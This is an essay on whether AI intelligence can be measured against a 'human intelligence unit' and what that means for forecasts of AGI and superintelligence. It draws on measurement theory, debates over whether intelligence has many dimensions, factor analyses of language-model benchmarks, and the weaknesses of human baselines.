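# The "one human intelligence unit" argument: can AI be measured against humans, and can superintelligence be dated if it cannot?

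## What a human intelligence unit would be, and the argument that there cannot be one

The human intelligence unit (HIU) is a proposed measure for artificial intelligence (AI). One ordinary human mind counts as 1, and a machine is rated as a multiple of that, much as an engine's horsepower is a multiple of one horse. Thomas Frey (2014), a futurist, proposed the unit in a column that December but had more or less given it up by the end of the column because he could not work out what it would measure. His difficulty suggests a wider argument. If nobody can say how much intelligence a person has, it is unclear what forecasters are predicting when they name the year in which machines will have as much.

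Human level is the performance a machine must reach to count as equal to humans, and the phrase is incomplete until someone specifies which humans and which tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a human, though definitions differ on which tasks and which humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated threshold, usually given as a probability distribution over years.

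Thresholds with similar names can differ greatly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extinction risk, includes a survey definition of "high-level machine intelligence" that requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AGI, as defined above, requires machines to do only most tasks, about as well as humans and at any price. A forecaster could therefore give very different dates for the two while assuming the same rate of AI progress.

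### Frey's proposal

Frey started from a public disagreement about AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was calling it only a tool, while Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning that it could destroy humanity. Frey thought nobody had a real way to measure how potent AI was, and he asked how anyone would recognise a threat without one. So he proposed a standard, and illustrated it with a shopper twenty years in the future comparing three household robots in a store, with ratings of 4.6, 12.4 and 24.0 HIU on their tags. The rating would help the shopper choose between a robot that only follows orders and one that can debate current issues.

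The worry about danger is a weaker argument for the unit than it seems. People could recognize a dangerous fire before thermometers existed, and a general rating of intelligence might be a poor warning of danger anyway. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* is that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. If so, a rating of 0.6 HIU would not show that a system is safe. The shopping example is a better argument for the unit, because a buyer does want one number for comparing different machines.

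Frey then tried to list what the number would cover, including thinking, reasoning, determination, motivation, emotional values, memories, fears and frailty. He concluded that this was an "infinity plus one" question, more suited to philosophical debate than to a meaningful integer. The difficulty arose partly because he included traits such as fear and frailty, which are not in the mainstream psychological definition of intelligence. That definition, which *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) takes as common ground with AI research, covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas and learning. Even with the other traits removed, there are still half a dozen abilities and no rule for adding them up.

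### Why horsepower worked

Frey's model was James Watt, who needed to tell customers what his steam engines could do and compared them with the horses those customers already owned. Watt watched horses turn a mill wheel 12 feet in radius. A horse walking the rim covers 2π × 12 feet, or about 75.4 feet, each turn. At 144 turns an hour, or 2.4 a minute, it walks about 181 feet a minute. Watt judged that the horse pulled with 180 pounds of force. Work is force times distance, so the horse did 180 × 181, or roughly 32,600, foot-pounds of work a minute. One foot-pound is the work of lifting a pound by a foot. In 1783 Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton settled on 33,000 foot-pounds a minute.

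Horsepower succeeded as a unit because horses and engines do the same physical work, such as pumping water out of a mine. The engineer Thomas Savery had already compared them in 1702, eighty years before Watt's figure, when he described an engine that would raise as much water as two horses. Since the common task already existed, Watt only had to choose the size of the unit.

He did not need horses to be alike, either. John Smeaton had put the output of a horse at 22,916 foot-pounds a minute and John Desaguliers at 44,000, nearly twice as much. At the Iowa State Fair in 1925 the peak measurement, over a few seconds, was close to 15 horsepower. None of this hurts the unit. Had Watt taken Desaguliers's figure, every engine's rating would have dropped by a quarter, and an engine twice as powerful as another would still have had twice the number. An arbitrary choice of "ordinary human" would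 be just as harmless to the HIU if people and machines had some equivalent of the foot-pound in common. (The comparison has kept its appeal: Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *Unbridled mental power*, set AI beside the human mind as the engine once stood beside the horse.)

A related unit, "nominal horsepower", was less successful. In the early nineteenth century engineers estimated it from the area and speed of the pistons, assuming a fixed steam pressure of 7 pounds per square inch. HMS Dee had a nominal horsepower of 200, but the power calculated from actual cylinder pressures was 272. For HMS Penelope, the figures were 600 and 4,703. The formula tracked the size of the machinery, which was a fair guide to power only while steam pressures stayed low. Any HIU based on a convenient proxy for intelligence risks becoming inaccurate in the same way.

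### Two substitutes that fail

One stand-in that Frey considered was a great achievement, the Apollo Moon landing, divided by the number of people who worked on it. He dropped the idea almost at once, asking what it would measure and how it could compare a robot doing laundry with a self-driving car, or with Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The division gives only a headcount. If N people put a crew on the Moon, the mission took N HIUs by definition, which doesn't help an engineer rate a machine. The engineer would have to know how many of the N people the machine could replace, and that depends on the job, because a computer that replaced a thousand people doing trajectory calculations could not replace a welder.

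The other stand-in counts signals in the brain. In an earlier column, Frey had described a "synaptical currency" that would value a person's contribution to a project by synapse firings. For the HIU, he gave a range of 86 billion neural signals a second, for a person in deep meditation, to 17.2 trillion, for a person having a "category-five epiphany." The high end is 200 times the low end. The same person would therefore score 0.005 HIU while meditating if the high end were the standard, or 200 HIU during the epiphany if the low end were, which is more than eight times the score of the best robot in the shop.

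The figures come from the neuroscientist Astra Bryant, who was answering a high-school student's question in NeuWrite West's *Ask a Neuroscientist!*. She multiplied 86 billion neurons by 1 and by 200 firings a second, the rough range for a single "typical" neuron. Frey added the references to meditation and epiphany. Bryant stressed that real rates depend on the type of neuron and on what the brain is doing, and she called such back-of-the-envelope calculations "absolutely meaningless". The 200-fold range therefore mostly reflects how crude the estimate is, and nobody had measured one person's brain moving between the two ends. The true low end may be even lower, since AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cites recordings from rat cortex in which single neurons fired less than once every ten seconds.

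Better data on neurons would not fix the unit, because a count of signals measures activity inside the brain, whereas horsepower measures work delivered. Counting signals is like rating a horse by its heartbeat. Frey rejected the count on other grounds, calling it "little more than a horsepower rating for the brain" that loses passion, ingenuity and imagination. That comparison is too generous, because a real horsepower rating for the brain would measure its output.

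### What kind of number "12.4 HIU" is

Suppose somebody did find a respectable test of intelligence for both people and robots. Whether its results could appear on the shop's tags would depend on the type of scale it produced. Three types from the standard classification, by the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens, matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists street numbers as an example in its table of Stevens's scales. Number 40 is further along the road than number 20, but not necessarily twice as far. An interval scale also has equal steps. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero. A four-metre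 plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, whether they are measured in metres or feet. *Theory of measurement* distinguishes ratio scales from interval scales by how much we can choose. We can choose only the unit for mass, but both the unit and the zero point for ordinary temperature.

Labelling a robot "12.4 HIU" means that it has 12.4 times the intelligence of one human, which requires a ratio scale. On an interval scale, adding 10 to every score is legitimate because the gaps between scores stay the same. If a human scores 1 and three robots score 4.6, 12.4 and 24.0, this moves the human to 11 and the middle robot to 22.4, so a robot that was rated at about twelve humans is now rated at about two. An ordinal scale is weaker still, because it only ranks the robots third, second and first.

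Existing tests of human intelligence do not reach this standard. Stevens's table lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark. An IQ of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. The HIU would also require defining zero intelligence, and it is not obvious where between a stone and a thermostat that zero would fall.

### The argument

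The step from a missing unit to a doubt about forecasts goes like this:

1. Dating human-level AI requires a quantity that humans and machines share.
2. Intelligence is not one quantity.
3. Humans have no single value of it.
4. Measures that work for humans do not carry over to machines.
5. So forecasts of the date have no definite object.

This argument is a reconstruction. Frey doubts the unit, and his column contains most of premises 2 and 3, but he does not draw the conclusion about forecasts. He makes loose forecasts himself. He expects general AI to bring immeasurable benefits "over the coming decades" in the full text, *Our Newest Unit of Measure*, on his website, Futurist Speaker. He also predicts there that all AI will eventually fail, but that is a separate claim, based on the idea that self-sufficient beings lose their purpose.

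Premises 2, 3 and 4 give partly independent reasons why the requirement in premise 1 might not be met. Intelligence might be many quantities, it might be one quantity on which people differ too much to supply a standard, or a standard that works for people might mean nothing for a machine. Any one of these would be enough in a strong enough form. A critic could reply to premise 1 that a date requires only a threshold for machines to cross, which is much less than a ratio scale.

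Premise 3 looks the weakest on its own, because horses had no single value either, but it is stronger when combined with premise 2. Horses differ in how hard they pull, which is easy to average, whereas people differ in what they are good at. On Futurist Speaker, Frey compares people to wheels with flat spots: each rolls badly alone, but a thousand side by side on one axle roll smoothly. If that is right, "one human" may be the wrong sample size for a unit, since much of what humans achieve comes from people working together.

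The best evidence for premise 4 is a student project. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to submit their programs to a special battery of IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would do so soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that something close to it had happened eight years earlier. A third-year undergraduate, in a quarter of a semester's work, had helped to produce a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It looked for a few kinds of number sequence, such as 7, 10, 13, 16, and used a list of 25,143 words to answer questions about missing prefixes and suffixes. On other types of question it got the score expected from random guessing. No one thought the program was intelligent. IQ tests depend on abilities that almost all humans share but don't check for them, so a machine can have the tested skill without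 any of those abilities.

Testers set the difficulty of an IQ question by how many people in a reference population get it right. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's second point is that machines have no such population, so the notion of an average machine is "ridiculous", and a programmer can build a machine that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. For the same reason, it is unclear whether machines have a general factor (g), the statistical factor that summarises why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

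Even so, this supports premise 4 only for tests calibrated on humans. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want to replace such tests with universal ones, valid for people, animals and machines, in which an item's difficulty is defined mathematically, based roughly on the length of the shortest program that generates the answer. On an early version, the C-test, people's scores correlated strongly with IQ. But the same small program also did slightly better than humans on the C-test. A mathematical definition of difficulty was evidently not enough by itself, though one test's failure does not show that every such test must fail.

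### Who else shared the worry

Frey was a columnist, but specialists had the same problem. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report to policymakers from a London think-tank called the Sapience Project, listed "Can we prove AIs are becoming more intelligent?" as an open question. Critics were dismissing each advance as a minor application of old technology in systems that remained narrow and brittle. Eden thought a good metric might settle how much more intelligent AI had become, but he did not think one existed. He observed that experts define both human-level AI and AGI by comparison with humans, while IQ and g leave out creative genius, strategic talent and social competence, and are not useful for assessing animals or machines. He thought better of "universal intelligence", a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores an agent by how well it does in its environment,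 but noted that it depends on a quantity that is hard if not impossible to establish. According to a published endorsement of Hernández-Orallo's *The Measure of All Minds*, there is "no current way to measure different intelligences on a common scale".

Eden's view is useful here because he took the risks of AI seriously and was not arguing against forecasting. In the same report, he wrote that experts largely agree on the timeframe for human-level AI and discussed a technological upheaval by around 2045. He did not explain how experts could agree on when machines would reach a level that, by his own account, nobody knew how to measure. The numbered argument is an attempt to turn this tension into an objection.

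*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of scepticism about AI risk, does not include Frey among its 139 references. Its closest category is "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", which includes the view that intelligence is a messy collection of task-specific tricks with no crisp formal definition. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that a machine that had mastered all our tricks would still be dangerous. That is a fair reply to someone who infers safety from vagueness, but Frey inferred nearly the opposite, that an unmeasured danger might go unnoticed. The reply also doesn't refute the numbered argument, since a machine can be dangerous even if no one can say when it will match us.

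*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), an earlier survey, does not mention Frey either. It sorts objections into six groups (priorities, technical, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous), and none of the named objections is about measurement. The miscellaneous group includes an "argument from Wooly Definitions", which Yampolskiy names but considers too weak to describe. Premise 2 does appear in a list of objections he leaves for future work. It comes from the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that intelligence "is not a single dimension" and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept.

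## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Kelly's remark comes from *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. Audiences at his talks kept asking whether machines would become so much smarter than people that humanity would go extinct. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thought this worry wrongly assumed that an animal, a genius and a future machine could be ranked on a single scale, like sounds by loudness. If no such scale exists, premise 2 is true, and it is hard to see what "the year machines pass us" could mean.

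### The case for many dimensions

Kelly compares the single line of intelligence with the idea of evolution as a ladder. He calls the ladder unscientific because bacteria and cockroaches, like humans, come from three billion years of successful reproduction. He thinks intelligence has no ladder either, because it is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial logic and short-term memory, and each can be strong or weak separately. If intelligence had one dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank a list of eight animals that includes an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, but nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is poor at many other kinds of thinking.

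Kelly thinks machines are lopsided in the same way. He expects engineers to keep inventing new kinds of thinking, just as aircraft designers invented a kind of flight that no bird uses, and he would call the results alien rather than superhuman. He also thinks engineering trade-offs rule out a mind that is best at everything, because a machine built for every job does each one worse than a specialised machine would. After 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task that person does.

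The animal list is better evidence against a complete ranking than against a rough one. Most people would put the gorilla above a clam without hesitating. Some pairs can have a clear order even if no single ranking covers them all, so it matters a lot whether humans and some future AI are such a pair.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully that nobody can reduce intelligence to one number without making arbitrary choices. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They reason that there are enormously many of both, and no natural way to list or weigh them.

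They call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people revise it once machines meet it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. A model could list every type of task, give each a weight and combine a system's scores into a single figure, such as 3.56, but another model, about as plausible, would give a very different figure. The standard is arguably unprincipled because it measures intelligence by the talents of one species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at some human skills, such as spelling.

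A shifting standard is the least serious of these problems for a forecaster, who can write down a threshold in advance and keep to it. Measuring AI against humans is also defensible when the question is whether machines can replace or overpower humans. Vagueness is harder to avoid, because someone still has to decide how much each ability counts toward the threshold.

All this would matter less if one measurable capacity lay behind performance in every domain, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one does. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is unclear why that skill belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would omit a large part of what human minds do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that theorists constructed "general intelligence" and could have constructed it differently.

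They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one domain, with errors that few humans would make. On this view, a high IQ score does not show that a system has general ability, and a ridiculous mistake does not show that it lacks it, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it.

### Uneven abilities in current models

AI researchers call this pattern "jagged intelligence", a term coined in 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, an April 2026 article in The Indian Express, gives the example of a software engineer who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

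AI systems outscore human experts on some tests and fall well below people on others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time. People are right 90.1% of the time, according to R&D World, a trade publication that reviewed the Index's comparisons with humans. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the best AI score was 93% and the experts' was 81.2%. On PaperArena, which tests work with scientific papers, AI scored 38.8% and experts with PhDs scored 83.5%.

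Weaknesses like the one with clocks may not last, but newer models have others. In November 2026, a Google DeepMind team, Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 prompts that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team contrasts such questions with recent AI achievements, such as formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly on every run. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were due to errors in visual perception.

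The exam makes the weakness look somewhat worse than it is. Its designers started only from questions that at least one model on a trial panel had got wrong, and people would occasionally fail too if one error in a batch counted as failure. Still, a system that helps with research mathematics but sometimes miscounts mugs is a fair example of strange intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel built on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) distinguishes them from "strict AGI", a system whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. A chatbot can already produce a ten-page paper in seconds, so to turn it into a strict AGI, its developers would have to slow it down as well as repair its deficits. She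 sees no reason why they would make a product worse just to meet a definition. Savant systems might therefore develop into superintelligence without passing through a humanlike stage. If she is right, a forecast of superintelligence could come true even if strict AGI never arrived.

### How the weights pick the winner

Suppose a human and a machine take tests of mathematics, programming and reading a visual scene, each scored from 0 to 10. The human gets 5 on all three. The machine gets 10, 9 and 2.

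| | Mathematics | Programming | Scenes | Equal weights | Weights 0.15, 0.15, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Machine | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4.25 |

With equal weights the machine wins, 7 to 5. An evaluator who cares mostly about scenes might choose weights of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7, which give the machine 1.5 + 1.35 + 1.4 = 4.25, so it loses to the human's 5. The result changes without anyone being mistaken about what either can do. If scenes have weight *w* and the other two tests share the rest equally, the machine's total is 9.5 − 7.5*w*, which falls below 5 once *w* is above 0.6. An evaluator could also drop the weights and compare the machine's worst score with the human's, in which case the human wins 5 to 2.

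The question "Has this machine reached human level?" therefore has no answer here until someone chooses a rule for combining the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the ability profile, which lists the scores separately, does not supply that rule. But a company that wants a programmer has a reason to give some scores more weight than others. The problem arises only for people who want to judge intelligence in general, because they have no purpose to guide their choice of weights.

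### When the weights stop mattering

If the machine's score for scenes rises from 2 to 5, its scores become 10, 9 and 5. It then equals the human on one ability and beats the human on the others, so it ranks higher under every set of positive weights. One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one.

Dominance also works with simpler scales. A weighted total needs scores with equal steps, because otherwise a tester could stretch the top of one scale and change the winner. Dominance depends only on how the two systems rank on each ability, so ordinal scores are enough, and the lack of a ratio scale, which invalidates the HIU, is not a problem.

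The standard definition of superintelligence comes close to requiring dominance. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This allows a few exceptions, but they matter less because the machine must be far ahead in the other domains. For example, a human might score 5 on each of ten abilities, while a machine scores 20 on nine of them and 4 on the tenth. An evaluator would have to put about 94% of the total weight on the tenth ability before the human came out ahead, compared with 60% in the three-test example.

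Superintelligence can therefore be a clearer notion than equality with a human, because the weights matter most when the verdict is "equal". Its boundaries are still vague, since someone has to decide how much is "greatly" and which domains are "of interest", and a long enough list of domains will always include something that humans do better. But a forecast of superintelligence depends less on the choice between Model X and Model Y.

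The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He accepted that intelligence has many dimensions, and that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Google's search engine is "quite meaningless". But he argued that a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standards. He added that a machine could be dangerous without doing so. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive because humans allow it.

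Kelly replies that no machine will ever exceed us on everything. He may be right, but this prediction is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because to make it he has to know what it would be like if a machine did exceed us. The trade-off behind the prediction is also weaker than it looks, because trade-offs bind a designer who has a fixed budget. A bigger or newer machine can be better than an old one at every task, as a modern phone is better than a computer from the 1980s. A machine could also beat humans at everything without beating every specialised machine. And a system that can hand a chess position to a chess program gets much of the benefit of specialisation without being specialised itself.

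### The supersized machines

One reply is a spoof paper dated 1 April 2017, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, in which Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage and seven colleagues offer seven proofs that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One proof is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. It could mean matching the average person's height, volume, weight, or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and people who talk of supersized machines have no particular metric in mind. The paper adds that there are infinitely many such metrics, and that any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some and smaller on others, as machines are today. It concedes in a footnote that some systems, such as lamp posts, already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions".

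The argument has the same form as Kelly's, and its conclusion is absurd, because a container ship is larger than a person on any measure anyone would use. So a property can have many sides, no agreed formula and no exact human value, and something can still plainly exceed humans in it. This seems to me a decisive refutation of "meaningless".

The comparison with physical size helps much less with dates. If someone asked when machines first became as large as humans, whether the first long ladder counted would depend entirely on the metric, because a four-metre ladder is taller than its owner but weighs far less. A container ship is an easy case because it is nowhere near the boundary, whereas a forecaster of human-level AI is asking when the boundary is crossed.

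The comparison with size also favors the optimist too much. Geometry ties height, volume and weight together, so an object that keeps growing in its usual proportions must eventually exceed a human on all three. No such geometric link makes mathematics and scene-reading improve together, so whether they do is a statistical question.

### The general factor in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, though the scores are only loosely related. Charles Spearman found this pattern in children's test results in 1904 and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores.

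Those two figures are nearly equivalent. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the best single summary of the scores, called the first principal component, captures (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* of the variance. For twelve tests at 0.45 that is 5.95 / 12, or about 50%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 1/12, or about 8%. A single score based on g is therefore useful, but it leaves about half of the differences unexplained.

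Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the pattern. Few dispute the pattern, but it could also arise if each test drew on an overlapping sample of many small processes, or if different abilities strengthened one another during childhood.

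Even if psychological g is real, it would not give Frey his unit. In December 2026, the writer Mike Brock restated the sceptical case in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, using a test from the psychologist Joel Michell. Under this test, any amount of a true quantity is made up of smaller amounts, as a length is. An IQ score does not meet the test because it only ranks a person relative to others.

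Another problem, which gets less attention, is that g describes differences between people, so an ability that everyone has to about the same degree contributes almost nothing to it. Most sighted adults can pick out a mug on a crowded table, for example, so g barely reflects that ability, even though a machine without it would lack something important about human minds.

### Factor analyses of AI models

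Machines need not have a general factor. Among programs built for a single task, such as a chess program that cannot drive and a self-driving car that cannot play chess, skill at one task would have no relation to skill at another, or a negative one. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are different because their developers train each of them on a vast range of text and try to make it good at many things.

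In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and found mostly positive correlations, averaging 0.56. Three factors (comprehension, reasoning and prediction of the next words in a text) fitted the scores better than one and together explained 82% of the variance. The team concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The team acknowledged that the fit was somewhat poor, and 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks.

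Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Across scores on 12 tests, one general factor explained about 66% of the variance. They had expected separate factors for several human-style abilities, but could not fit a statistical model with those factors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They settled on a general factor plus one for knowledge and reading combined. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks (standard tests for AI). It treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

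The research group Epoch AI got a lower figure in its 2025 analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variance. The second was small and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents, for instance in operating a computer, but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

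The share ranges from about half to three-quarters, and one study found three factors instead of one. The *ADELE technical blog*, from an AI evaluation project, attributes such conflicts to data that do not meet the method's preconditions. One precondition is that the tests should cover most aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for humans.

Release dates also distort the results. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Scores on different benchmarks can correlate for a similar reason when a sample mixes old and new AI models. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, but warned that a wide spread of release dates raises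 such correlations.

Krakauer measured the effect using 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance. He then subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, leaving how much better or worse each model scored than expected for its date. After this correction, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and the first component explained 77% of the variance, which is what the formula gives for five tests with that correlation. A large general factor therefore remains, at least in this small sample.

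He also argues that the factor is breaking up as models specialise, which the data support less well. Among models released since September 2024, the factor's share of the variance was 64% on four benchmarks, but there were only four such models, and unrelated scores for four models could easily give a first component that large. His other evidence is that once he removed the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. But removing a component to which five tests contribute almost equally makes the remainders nearly cancel out, which alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The negative correlations are therefore little evidence about whether getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another.

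### What a common factor among models can prove

With a general factor this large, most reasonable weightings of abilities put two models in the same order, and the better one often matches or beats the other on every ability. Kelly's position is therefore too strong, because "smarter than last year's model" usually has a clear meaning, even though "smarter than a squirrel" may not.

The factor does not explain why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs everything, so improving it improves the model at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for progress on each. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding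 and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has studied for every exam. Forecasters can treat progress on today's tests as good evidence about untested abilities only in a deep world.

The factor also doesn't determine where humans belong on the scale. Suppose every machine has the same profile as the one in the table, scaled up or down, so that a machine of size *t* scores 10*t* in mathematics, 9*t* in programming and 2*t* on scenes (ignoring the ceiling of 10). All three abilities then correlate perfectly across machines, one component explains 100% of the variance, and *t* is a ratio scale. But the human, who scores 5 in each ability, doesn't fit this profile at any *t*. With equal weights, a machine matches the human's overall score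 at *t* = 0.71. With weights of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7, it does so at *t* = 1.18. It equals or beats the human in all three abilities only from *t* = 2.5.

Something like this happens with real data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tries to put people on the scale that Epoch AI uses to combine models' benchmark scores into one number. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty suits both, and the post tries four axes instead. Premise 2 is therefore mostly wrong about comparisons between similar AI models but mostly right about close comparisons between AI and people. In the example with the scaled machines, the most demanding reading of "human level" requires a machine three and a half times as large as the least demanding reading does.

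## Which humans set the human level

The human in that example had one fixed profile, but premise 3 is that real humans have none. In one sense this is obviously true, because people differ from each other and each does better with more time, a library or a few colleagues. "Human level" could refer to the median adult, a specialist in her own field, the best individual alive, a team, or humanity as a whole, each with or without the internet. But horses also differ, and horsepower is still used as a unit. The premise undermines forecasts only if the choice of humans changes the date substantially and nobody has a good reason to choose one group over another.

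### One test, several human levels

GPQA, the set of hard science questions mentioned earlier, has 448 questions with four answer choices each, so guessing scores about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field scored only 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web and more than half an hour per question. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards.

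Most developers now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way inflates the scores of the experts whose answers decided the selection, so a new panel makes a better baseline. OpenAI recruited one for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model. The PhD holders on the panel scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Stanford's AI Index uses a higher expert figure, 81.2%.

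GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, above the skilled outsiders and presumably above the median adult, who would do little better than guess. In September 2024 o1 scored 77.3% and became the first model to beat OpenAI's panel, though it would have lost to experts who scored 81.2%. OpenAI's o3 passed that figure too in December 2024, scoring 87.7% according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of comparisons between AI and experts. By September 2026 the best models scored about 95%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page had stopped testing new ones. Whether GPT-4 and o1 beat humans therefore depends on which humans are chosen, but that choice changes the date when AI passed the human level by less than two years.

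The expert score is effectively that of a small team, because in the original study physicists answered the physics questions and chemists the chemistry questions. For a single human answering every question, 34% may be the fairer figure. o1's average also hides its weaker subjects. It got 92.8% in physics but 64.7% in chemistry, so a good chemist might still have beaten it in her own field. OpenAI warned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects.

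Tools and time can matter as much as expertise. Margondai and colleagues describe a Microsoft-affiliated test of 304 difficult medical cases, in which an AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% correctly and 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists, and the testers did not let them search for information or consult colleagues, as doctors normally would with a baffling patient. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. Margondai and colleagues report that with 32 hours, the humans outscored the agents two to one.

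### What is wrong with the baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of a particular group of people on a test, and many baselines measure even that group poorly. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists the main faults: small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. The people tested are often those who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers.

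These faults are still common. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests whether models know how likely they are to be right, uses one volunteer as its human baseline. The volunteer answered all 200 questions in a single session, with internet access and exactly one minute for each. Fifteen models each took the same test three times, so the results show how much a model varies between runs, but not how much people vary.

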